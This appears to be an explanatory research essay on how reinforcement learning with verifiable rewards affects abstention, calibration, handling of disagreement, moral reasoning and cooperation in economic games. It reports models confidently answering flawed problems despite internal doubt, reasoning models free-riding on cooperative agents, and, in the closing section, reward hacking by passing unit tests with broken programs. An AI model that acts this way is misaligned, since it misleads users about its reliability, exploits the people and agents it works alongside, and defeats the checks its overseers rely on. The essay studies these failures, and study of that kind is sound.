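A simple calculation shows why a larger share of unanswerable problems can be harmful. Suppose a fraction $u$ of the problems has no answer, and the model cannot tell which ones. Refusing earns $u$ on average. Answering earns $(1-u)p$, where $p$ is the chance of getting the problem right if it is sound. Refusing is therefore better whenever

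$$p < \frac{u}{1-u}$$

If 10% of the problems are faulty and the model can't detect which ones, it should refuse problems it has less than an 11% chance of solving. At 30% the threshold is 43%, and at 50% the model should refuse everything. A model that can detect some of the faulty problems will do better, but it can still gain by refusing hard problems that are sound. When Song and colleagues raised the share of faulty problems from zero to 50%, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for the Llama model.

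Refusal learned entirely from mathematics problems also spread to questions on other subjects. On factual questions with no answer, such as "where are all aliens located?", Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 9% of the time after ordinary RLVR and 99% after training with unanswerable mathematics problems. Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. Their evidence is incomplete, because all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%.

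### Doubts that disappear before the final answer

One AbstentionBench question is how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 meters above the ground. Kirichenko and colleagues removed some of the information in the original problem. The model s1.1 wrote in its chain of thought that the length of the ladder was missing. It then tried several lengths, worked backward from the multiple-choice options, and gave a final answer of $6\sqrt{2}$ meters per second without mentioning the missing length.

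When the judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty, including on questions that the model should simply have answered. The developers of s1.1 had trained it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work, so some of the doubt it expressed may be a matter of style. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate, but it abstained no more often on incomplete arithmetic problems and less often on another set of word problems.

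Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested whether models that answer unanswerable mathematics problems have detected the fault in them. They studied three distilled models and two Qwen3 models. In the main comparison, the prompt invited the models to abstain, but they did so only between 17% and 54% of the time. The researchers then interrupted the reasoning of models that had failed to abstain and asked for an immediate answer. Models that had repeated themselves until they reached the length limit abstained at some point in more than half of cases. Simple classifiers could also predict from most models' internal activity whether a problem was answerable, with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning.

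The researchers also asked the models to explain why a problem was unanswerable, and many did so correctly, but the models could infer from the request that something was wrong. Their best evidence comes from an intervention that monitored the internal signal and encouraged the model to abstain when it was strong. The weakest model's abstention rate rose from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell only from 62% to 61%. Kirichenko and colleagues also raised abstention in reasoning and conventional models with a prompt that described when not to answer. Since the same models abstain more often with a little encouragement, much of the failure comes from their disposition to answer.

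Admitting that a sound problem is too hard is a different skill from detecting a faulty one. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to label each question they could not answer as either unclear or beyond their ability. On reasoning problems, the conventional version of Qwen3-235B scored 84.8 out of 100 at recognizing its own limits, while the version trained to reason at length scored 0.0. Both solved about 80% of the answerable problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning models assume a solution must exist, and so label the question unclear when they fail to find one. However, GPT-5 mini, also a reasoning model, had the highest score, 89.5, and on factual questions the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models recognized their limits better when reasoning.

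Questions that take a false claim for granted are a more common problem in ordinary use. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) wrote five requests for each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim. They tested six models with reasoning off or at a minimum, and then with it on. Reasoning improved overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points, but the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded a supporting article.

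Reasoning also made the responses more decisive. On partly true claims, where the right response was neutral, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 18.5% to 5.0%. The researchers read 240 responses in which a model had endorsed a false claim, and found expressions of uncertainty in 57% of the chains of thought. Most of these comparisons use the same trained model with and without reasoning, so they show the effect of reasoning at the time of answering but don't isolate the effect of RLVR.

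### Does stated confidence mean anything?

A model that always answers can still be useful if it gives a probability that each answer is right. To measure calibration, researchers usually group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. This average is the calibration error, and 0 is perfect. A model that gives 90% confidence for every answer but is right half the time has an error of 0.40.

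Zeng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved calibration. On the AIME competition problems, calibration error was 0.75 for a conventional 32-billion-parameter model, 0.24 for a distilled one, and 0.18 for Skywork-OR1, which had further reinforcement learning. Most of the drop from 0.75 came from getting more answers right. The conventional model solved only 10% of the problems and the distilled one 66%. If both were overconfident at every level, their average stated confidence was about 85% and 90%, so the distilled model was, if anything, slightly more confident. Skywork-OR1 was less confident, solving 51% of the problems with an average stated confidence of at most about 70%.

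Several papers reach the opposite conclusion. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes models trained with RLVR as systematically overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-8B became more confident during GRPO training on mathematics, and its calibration error on AIME rose from 0.31 to 0.36.

Part of the disagreement disappears when researchers test the same model inside and outside its training domain. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and separately on mathematics. The last column shows results for a different reward they designed to improve calibration.

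| Training and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after RLVR | Calibration error before | After RLVR | With the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, six other tasks | 53.3% | 53.9% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, same task | 56.1% | 72.9% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, five other tasks | 47.8% | 52.5% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

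After RLVR, the calibration error is almost exactly the share of wrong answers. On HotpotQA, the model was wrong 37% of the time and its calibration error was 0.37. On the six other tasks, the figures were 46% and 0.46. A model that assigns nearly 100% confidence to every answer would show this pattern. Calibration improved on the training task only because accuracy rose toward the model's confidence. Accuracy improved little on the other tasks, so it did little to offset the overconfidence.

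*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) found the same pattern in three models trained on mathematics. One was a distilled Llama model, which makes it the closest match to the comparison by Zeng and colleagues. RLVR lowered the Llama model's calibration error on mathematics from 0.63 to 0.35 but raised it on other tasks from 0.44 to 0.53. The model's stated confidence on mathematics also became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Skywork-OR1 scored 0.93 on the same measure on AIME.

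Lee and Lee changed only the training of each model, so their results are better evidence than Zeng and colleagues' comparison of public models about what a reward for correctness does by default. Skywork-OR1 is still a useful counterexample because its confidence was informative after extensive reinforcement learning.

### Paying for honest confidence

The new reward in the table uses the Brier score, a measure that forecasters have long used to grade probabilities. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $V = 1$ for a correct answer and $V = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

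$$R = V - (q - V)^2$$

A wrong answer given with complete confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer given with no confidence earns 0. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so the model gets the most reward for a given answer by stating its confidence accurately. The first term grows with $p$, so the model also gets the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 5% chance of being right, claiming certainty scores −0.90 on average, while claiming 5% confidence scores slightly above zero. The model is therefore still rewarded for answering, but users can ignore answers with low confidence.

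Some measures of honest forecasting could reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest guess. If the penalty were the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, an honest 50% guess would earn $0.5 + \ln 0.5$, or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0.

The Brier reward lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, with accuracy almost unchanged at 62.1%. On other tasks it cut the error to 0.21, which is still large but is about half the error of ordinary RLVR and well below the original model's. Asking the ordinary RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the benefit came from the training.

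Lee and Lee found a larger loss of accuracy with the same reward, which reduced the distilled Llama model's accuracy on mathematics from 59.5% to 52.1%. Accuracy was 56.7% with their own method, which also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning and penalizes high values when the answer is wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the reward also cannot teach a confidence value that the model never produces. For example, if a model always claims at least 95% confidence, training can never reward it for saying 30% when 30% is accurate.

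### Frontier models in late 2026

The best commercial models have improved quickly on a test that penalizes guessing. The test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), consists of difficult factual questions from economically important fields. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. A wrong answer therefore carries the penalty of 1 from the calculation above, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident.

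When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Across three 2026 versions of the company's *All evaluations* page, the top score rose from 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 44 for GPT-6 Astra. By late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48.

A model can score higher by answering more questions correctly or by abstaining instead of giving wrong answers. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and scored 20, so it answered about 37% incorrectly and abstained on at most 6%. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and scored 46, so it answered about 22% incorrectly and abstained on at most 10%. Fable 5.1 did better in both respects, but it still gave wrong answers, rather than abstaining, on roughly two-thirds of the questions it did not answer correctly.

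Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than abstaining, among those it doesn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon, run at a high reasoning setting, had the lowest rate in the late-2026 version, so strong reasoning models can abstain. But a model can have a low rate without knowing much. In the version that GPT-6 Astra led, a conventional model with only about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%.

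Developers publish little that explains these improvements. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Without scores from before and after each training stage, outsiders cannot tell whether developers changed the RLVR reward, added unanswerable problems, or undid the effect later with preference training.

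## Do models give one answer where reasonable people disagree?

A model that lacks a fact can say so or ask for it. But if a woman asks whether to give up her career to look after her father, "I don't know" is not much help. A better response explains why people answer differently, and might still recommend a choice. A model could instead give a single verdict, either because it doesn't detect the disagreement or despite detecting it.

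### Predicting how people will split

Researchers often pay several people, called annotators, to label the same piece of text, and the annotators often disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict how annotators will split. It used one dataset on hate speech, three on emotions in online posts, and one on which chatbot responses people find more helpful. Each prompt included the annotators' guidelines, told the model to consider why people might disagree, and asked what percentage of annotators would say yes.

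One measure is the average gap between the predicted and actual percentages of annotators who say yes. The other tests whether a model can tell divisive posts from clear ones. For this, Ni and colleagues calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual variances of the annotators' answers. If a share $p$ of annotators say yes, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when everyone agrees and highest, at 0.25, when they split evenly. The two measures can conflict.

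| | Annotators who say "hateful" | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Post 2 | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Post 3 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Average gap | | 20 points | 17 points |
| Variance correlation | | 0.98 | 0.28 |

Model A underestimates every split but ranks the posts correctly, so it could help a moderator choose which posts to review. Model B is closer on average but ranks the wrong post as the most divisive.

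The experiment paired reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which Ni and colleagues call RLVR models, with preference-trained models of the same size. The pairs came in five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters. Each pair was tested on five datasets, with and without solved examples in the prompt, which made 50 matched comparisons.

On the most contested items, where the minority was a third to half of the annotators, the RLVR-style model had the smaller gap in only 18% of comparisons. Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause. The preference-trained models did better in 70% of comparisons when they wrote a chain of thought first than when they answered immediately. Forcing the RLVR-style models to reason for longer made no significant difference on these items.

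On random samples, which contain many items that annotators agree on, the RLVR-style models had the smaller gap in 62% of comparisons. They seem to predict agreement more often, which is often right for ordinary posts and wrong for contested ones. The contested items also favor models that predict disagreement. A model that always answered 50% would be at most 17 points off on them, which is better than the average result for either kind of model.

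Ni and colleagues also read the reasoning for 40 posts on which R1 and DeepSeek's conventional V3 gave very different predictions. In 85% of cases, R1's reasoning treated the guideline as something everyone would apply in the same way, while V3's took into account people with different backgrounds. This sample is small and was chosen because the models disagreed, so the figure may not hold for ordinary posts. In one example, a post accused technology companies of meeting secretly to steal an election for the left. R1's reasoning did not count "the left" as a protected group, while V3's included the possibility that people on the left might be offended. Predictions of disagreement were not always right. For a post that read "DEFEND EUROPA", an R1 model predicted that 30% of annotators would see hate speech and its preference-trained counterpart predicted 60%, but none did.

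### Is RLVR responsible?

The 18% figure makes the RLVR-style models look worse than they were. It matches the published scores if a "win" means beating the preference-trained model both with and without a chain of thought. Averaged over all the contested comparisons, the gap was 25.5 points for the RLVR-style models, 25.1 for the preference-trained models answering immediately, and 22.5 for those models with a chain of thought. The RLVR-style models were about as accurate as preference-trained models that didn't reason, but reasoning didn't bring them the improvement it brought the preference-trained models.

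Most of the losses also came from models that were not themselves trained with RLVR. The four smaller RLVR-style models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, are distilled from R1. By the same strict definition of a win, they won 4 of 40 comparisons, while R1 won 5 of 10. R1's average gap was 22.7 points, compared with 23.8 for V3 with a chain of thought and 23.6 without. R1 also had preference training, which might have offset some harm from RLVR, but there is no sign in the comparison with V3 that RLVR made the model worse at predicting disagreement.

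In the smallest pair, Ni and colleagues replaced Meta's Llama model, which refused to classify hate speech, with Tülu 3.1, whose training ends with RLVR. As a result, the model labeled as preference-trained had gone through RLVR, while the one labeled as RLVR had not. The experiment is better evidence about imitating reasoning text than about RLVR.

Predicting disagreement is also different from calibration. Suppose 60% of annotators call a post hateful, and a model is 100% confident that the majority will say "hateful". The prediction is right, so it adds nothing to the calibration error. As a forecast of how many annotators will agree, however, 100% is off by 40 points. Training for honest confidence would not fix this if the answer key contains only majority labels, because full confidence is then the best response. If the key instead contained one annotator's label, drawn at random each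 time, the Brier reward from the previous section would be highest on average at a stated confidence of 60%.

### Do mathematics scores predict moral reasoning?

*MoReBench* (2025) scores how models reason about moral dilemmas without requiring a particular conclusion. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, some about everyday life and some about decisions an AI system might make on its own. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the scoring criteria, about 23 per dilemma. A criterion might be that the reasoning mentions a particular person's interests or explains how two duties conflict. An AI judge checks which criteria a model's reasoning meets.

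To test whether the criteria favored one side, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Across 14 reasoning models from 2025, the benchmark's moral-reasoning scores had correlations of only −0.25 to 0.22 with results on four other tests, which covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and user preference. The models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was strong in mathematics and programming, met only 27% of the weighing criteria.

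Mathematics scores seem to be a poor guide to moral reasoning, but the evidence is limited. The measured correlation between the two was 0.2, and with only 14 models, that is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The main moral reasoning scores are also based on the models' reasoning text, which for commercial models is usually a summary supplied by the company. Gemini's low score may therefore partly reflect what Google left out. Without a correction for length, scores for reasoning and for final responses were only weakly correlated, at 0.21, so users may not notice much of the difference between models.

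A low correlation across different companies' models also can't show what RLVR did to any one of them.

A model that always lists the considerations and never recommends anything handles disagreement poorly, as does one that gives a single answer too readily. Some models in *MoReBench* gave too little guidance. Claude Opus 4.1 met only 32% of the criteria about helping the user move forward, partly because it planned a "balanced analysis" without working out any concrete options.

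### Do reasoning models give more uniform verdicts?

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with people on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Each dilemma had 32 human verdicts on average, and the researchers asked each model for the same number. The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from OpenAI's models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. Even the best models often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually that the behavior was acceptable.

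The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. The models' ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's ten most common values. But OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini matched people's verdicts about as well as the conventional GPT-4o-mini, so a tendency to give one verdict is not specific to reasoning models.

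When Russo and colleagues gave the models sets of values that people tend to mention on each topic, the match with human judgments improved by 64%. The models could evidently reach other verdicts but didn't by default, which suggests a tendency rather than an inability. However, the researchers supplied the values, so the result doesn't show that the models could have come up with that variety on their own.

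One person asked the same question 32 times would probably be consistent too, and nobody would call that a fault. Consistency in a model is more concerning because millions of people can consult the same one. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) worries about a default verdict reaching many users who are inclined to defer to it.

Himmelreich followed up a report by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl that a reasoning model gave more utilitarian answers than a conventional one. Utilitarianism judges actions by their total effect on well-being. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge version, saving the five requires pushing someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. Himmelreich tried several wordings and collected 100 responses for each. The table shows how often four OpenAI models endorsed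 sacrificing one person.

| Model | Trolley, "Should I?" | Trolley, described in full | Footbridge, "Should I?" | Footbridge, described in full | Footbridge, "Is it permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (conventional) | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini (conventional) | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 5% | 43% | 9% |

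On the trolley problem, the apparent difference between reasoning and conventional models came mostly from GPT-4o refusing to answer or not committing to one. It agreed with the others once the prompt described the scenario. On the footbridge problem, GPT-4o always declined to endorse pushing the person, while o3-mini and o3 gave mixed answers to the full description. This is almost the reverse of what we would expect if reasoning training made models more uniform. Both reasoning models were more utilitarian than GPT-4o on the full description, but most of o3's difference disappeared when the question asked what was permissible.

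These differences are hard to interpret because GPT-4o's rate of utilitarian answers to the original trolley prompt fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, with the same wording and model version. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or other software around the model. OpenAI's models also differ in more than their RLVR training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of RLVR.

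*MoReBench* separately tested whether models can reason within a given ethical theory. On average, they scored 65.9 with Kantian ethics, which is based on duties, and 64.8 with utilitarianism. They scored 58.0 with virtue ethics, which concerns good character, and 56.7 with contractarianism, which derives morality from agreements between self-interested people. Because the prompts named the theory to use, these scores measure ability and don't show which theory a model favors when nobody names one. *MoReBench* suggests that the two highest-scoring theories may appear more often in academic writing, or that preference training may favor them.

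Preference training may also explain why models justify their choices in similar language. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas and classified their justifications by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. The two highest stages, which appeal to abstract principles, accounted for 86% of the models' responses but about 20% of human adults' reasoning. The average stage varied by just a third of a point between dilemmas.

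Kasat and colleagues suspect that human raters reward appeals to rights and universal principles, so models learn to use them everywhere. They compared reasoning-tuned, coding-tuned and conventional models and found no significant effect of training type on the stage, though the result was close to significance ($p = 0.065$). Two large reasoning models, R1 and a version of Qwen3, were among those whose stated reasons best matched their choices. If reasoning training caused that match, it may have made these models more consistent without making their language more uniform.

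### Why philosophy might suffer

Philosophical questions are an extreme case, because experts disagree about the answers and often about how to look for them. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Wei Dai (2024), a writer on AI risk, compared philosophy to the hands in AI-generated pictures, which at the time often had too many fingers. Useful images of hands were scarce in the training data, but anyone could recognize a badly drawn hand, and developers could take more photographs. High-quality philosophy is also scarce, but there is no quick way to produce more or to tell whether a model is improving. Image generators have since become much better at drawing hands, which is compatible with Dai's argument because people could always easily tell whether a hand looked right.

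Dai expects AI to speed up mathematics, technology and persuasion more than philosophy. In later comments, Dai says AI could slow philosophy down if it is better at making bad arguments convincing than at finding good ones. An AI that doesn't try to solve a problem is fairly easy to catch, but Dai warns that one that tries and fails may produce solutions that look good to people and to itself.

This argument doesn't require RLVR to damage anything. If RLVR improved a model's mathematics and left its philosophy unchanged, philosophy would still fall behind.

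*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint*, a 2026 essay on the blog Inspecting Intelligence, suggests that RLVR may damage models by narrowing the range of ideas they produce, making their writing worse in ways that are hard to notice, and teaching them not to admit uncertainty. A model that doesn't admit uncertainty could give a wrong answer to a factual question, or a confident answer to a question whose best response is "it depends", "nobody knows" or "the question is confused". Philosophers often reject a question as posed, but a checker that accepts only a final answer gives no reward for doing so.

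There is also reason to expect models trained on checkable tasks to do philosophy well. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* describes researcher Carl Shulman's proposal to build several superintelligent systems that form beliefs in different ways, find out which does best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask that system philosophical questions. The proposal depends on methods that work for checkable questions also working for philosophical ones, and Forethought acknowledges that they might not. The near-zero correlations in *MoReBench* are slight evidence against this, but they come from 14 fairly similar models that were far from superintelligent.

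*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* argues that sufficiently advanced AI will probably become able to do this kind of philosophy by default, and that the greater concern is whether it will be disposed to do it. Dai is less confident about the ability, but mentions that philosophy has an advantage over science because it doesn't have to wait for experiments. The 2026 essay also points out that philosophical research involves sustaining a long argument and checking each step, and RLVR probably helps with both.

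### A comparison that could settle the question

The essay's author knew of no test of whether models increasingly treat open questions as settled as RLVR continues. The moral-reasoning studies described above don't test this, because they compare finished models. AbstentionBench comes closer, since it includes questions that depend on opinion and tested Tülu 3 at successive stages of training. But it scores whether a response abstains, and a response can include a caveat without taking the alternatives seriously.

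The essay proposes comparing versions of one model from before and after each major kind of training. Trained philosophers would grade the answers, giving more weight to the reasoning than to the conclusion. They would check whether the model noticed a trap in the question, weighed alternatives and kept track of its uncertainty. Possible questions include "Which moral theory is correct?" and "Why did Gödel prove that arithmetic is inconsistent?" The second is a trap because Gödel did not prove that.

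To isolate the effect of RLVR, a developer could start from a checkpoint saved after supervised fine-tuning and train one copy with RLVR, one with preference training, and one with both, keeping the original as a control. Graders would not know which model wrote which response. The test should also include questions that sound philosophical but have settled answers, because otherwise a model could score well by calling every question controversial.

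Each copy should answer every question many times. If RLVR changes only the disposition, the typical response will get worse, but the best of many attempts will stay about as good, and prompting the model to consider whether the question is settled should restore most of the lost quality. If even the best attempts get worse, RLVR has probably damaged the ability. If the copies with and without RLVR do equally well, philosophy may still fall behind mathematics in the way Dai predicts, but removing RLVR would not help.

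It would be hard to find a starting checkpoint unaffected by RLVR. Developers often mix the training stages, and according to the essay, even a checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning has probably learned from the reasoning of earlier RLVR-trained models. The original checkpoint may also do badly for an unrelated reason, such as losing track of a long argument, so graders would need to score how a model handles uncertainty separately from the overall quality of its reasoning.

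Researchers could begin with open model families that have pretrained, conventional and reasoning versions, though the versions differ in more than RLVR. If an earlier checkpoint turns out to be better, the essay suggests developing it into a separate model for conceptual work. Some research might use both models, the less heavily trained one to propose ideas and the RLVR-trained one to look for flaws in them.

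## Does the training change how models treat others?

A model gives up nothing when it judges the footbridge problem, and it can give sound moral advice but still take more than its share or break a promise. To see how models act, researchers put them into games and simulated jobs where being generous or honest leaves them worse off.

### A game in which selfishness pays

In a public goods game, each player decides how much of an allowance to put into a shared pot. The pot grows, and everyone gets an equal share of it, including players who put nothing in. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents running the same model play for 15 rounds. Each agent got 20 tokens per round, and the pot grew by a factor of 1.6. If all seven share one pot and agent $i$ contributes $c_i$ tokens, its payoff is

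$$\pi_i = (20 - c_i) + \frac{1.6}{7}\sum_{j=1}^{7} c_j$$

If all the agents contribute all their tokens, each gets 32, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But an agent gets back only 0.23 tokens for each one it contributes. If one agent keeps its allowance while the other six contribute theirs, it gets 47.4 tokens and the others get 27.4 each.

In every round, the agents also chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that did not. Members of the first group had 20 extra tokens to spend, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target. If the six contributors each spend one token on punishing the free-rider, its 47.4 tokens drop to 29.4, less than it would have had by contributing. Punishment can therefore make free-riding unprofitable, but the punishers have to spend their own tokens. The prompts explained the rules and gave the recent history,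 without suggesting a goal.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Decisions to contribute 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

Every conventional model contributed more than every reasoning model. People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Among the reasoning models, the o1 models often gave little or nothing, while o3-mini at its low and medium settings mostly gave about half its allowance in every round, whatever the others did. At the high setting, o3-mini earned only 37 tokens per round, including the extra 20, because its agents' punishments destroyed more than their contributions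 created. It would have had 40 if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

o3-mini contributed more at its high reasoning setting than at its low one. However, the high setting and o1-preview had only one run each, and all the reasoning models came from OpenAI.

### Differences between developers

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models from four developers. In its public goods game, four players each chose whether to contribute their whole allowance to a shared pot. The pot was doubled and split equally, so a player got back half a point for each point they contributed. The paper also used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 single-round trials.

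| Conventional and reasoning version | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 96% and 20% | 95% and 16% |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100% and 2% | 96% and 3% |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 23% and 0% | 3% and 0% |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 99% and 93% | 100% and 96% |

Cooperation almost disappeared in Google's reasoning model and barely changed in Anthropic's. DeepSeek's conventional model already cooperated little, so there was little room for a decline. When another player had treated a third party selfishly, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 paid to punish that player in 59% of trials, compared with 98% for the conventional GPT-4o. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, however, punished slightly more often than the conventional V3.

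Li and Shirado then had mixed groups of GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups averaged 740. In groups with two of each, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by benefiting from GPT-4o's contributions. Over the rounds, GPT-4o's contributions fell more than o1's rose, and cooperation dropped from 57.5% to below 50%. A few selfish agents could therefore lower cooperation among agents that begin generously, although o1 also responded to generosity.

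### Is free-riding just the right answer?

Contributing nothing is the textbook solution for a player who wants the most money in a single round with no punishment. A model trained to find correct answers may recognize the game as an exercise and solve it. Its choice would then be weak evidence of how it would share work with a colleague. Consistent with this explanation, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that agents whose cooperation collapsed cited game theory's standard solution much more often than cooperative agents did.

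Two results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues replaced the usual instructions with a story, Llama still cooperated and o1-mini still mostly did not. Li and Shirado also used the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Giving nothing maximizes the divider's money, and this is easy to work out. The four reasoning versions gave away between 28% and 42% on average, so they were not simply maximizing their own payoff, although they gave less than their conventional counterparts, which gave between 41% and 50%.

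Even if the reasoning models are less generous, RLVR may not be the reason. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o break the decision into steps, without any further training, its cooperation fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps, which is most of the gap between GPT-4o and o1. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last was to "ensure self-interest", so the plan's wording may explain some of the drop. RLVR could still contribute indirectly by making a model reason at length whenever it faces a choice. But Claude also reasoned before answering and cooperated 93% of the time, so long reasoning doesn't always lead to selfish choices.

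The Claude comparison uses one model with reasoning switched on and off, so it cannot isolate the effect of training. Comparing V3 with R1 comes closest to testing RLVR, but the two also differ in their other training. V3's behavior also varied a lot with the setup. It cooperated in 23% of Li and Shirado's single-round games, yet it never gave five tokens or fewer in the 15-round game with punishments.

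### Training on payoffs alone

In a controlled experiment, *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) trained copies of three models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and then examined how they behaved outside the game. One copy of each model received only the game's payoffs as its reward, which a program can calculate. Two others received the payoffs plus a moral reward, based either on their moves or on an AI judge's opinion of their moral reasoning.

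Singh tested the copies on 30 short stories unrelated to the game. In one, a poor family needs medicine for a sick child while a wealthy customer waits. Each story offers four actions, which Singh had rated for qualities such as harm, deception and selfishness. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Untrained | Payoffs only | Payoffs and moral reward for moves | Payoffs and moral reward for reasoning |
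|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.086 | 0.069 | 0.065 | 0.072 |

Training on payoffs alone made almost no difference to the largest model's choices in the stories. Of the two smaller models, one improved and the other, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, got worse. Gemma also got worse when trained with moral rewards, so the payoffs were not clearly the cause. With 30 stories, differences this small could easily be due to chance. On a separate test of 200 moral judgments, payoff-only training changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. Moral rewards lowered the largest model's accuracy on that test from 78% to 66.5%, even though its choices in the stories improved slightly.

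Training may not have rewarded selfishness in the payoff-only models, which Singh calls "selfish". The opponent played tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the model's previous move. With typical payoffs, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector gets 5. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns 30 points and always defecting earns 14. A model that learns to take later rounds into account should therefore learn to cooperate.

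The experiment is evidence that a short period of training on payoffs does not automatically make a model's choices worse elsewhere, but it is a weak test of whether rewarding a model for selfishness in one setting makes it selfish in others. A stronger test would use an opponent that cooperates whatever the model does, so that exploiting it always earns the model more reward.

### When a model can pass without doing the task

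Checkers miss some errors, so a model may find a way to pass a unit test with a program that does not work. Researchers call this reward hacking. The checker gives such a program the same reward as an honest solution, so training makes reward hacking more common. The model may learn only a trick for coding tests, or it may learn to deceive people more widely.

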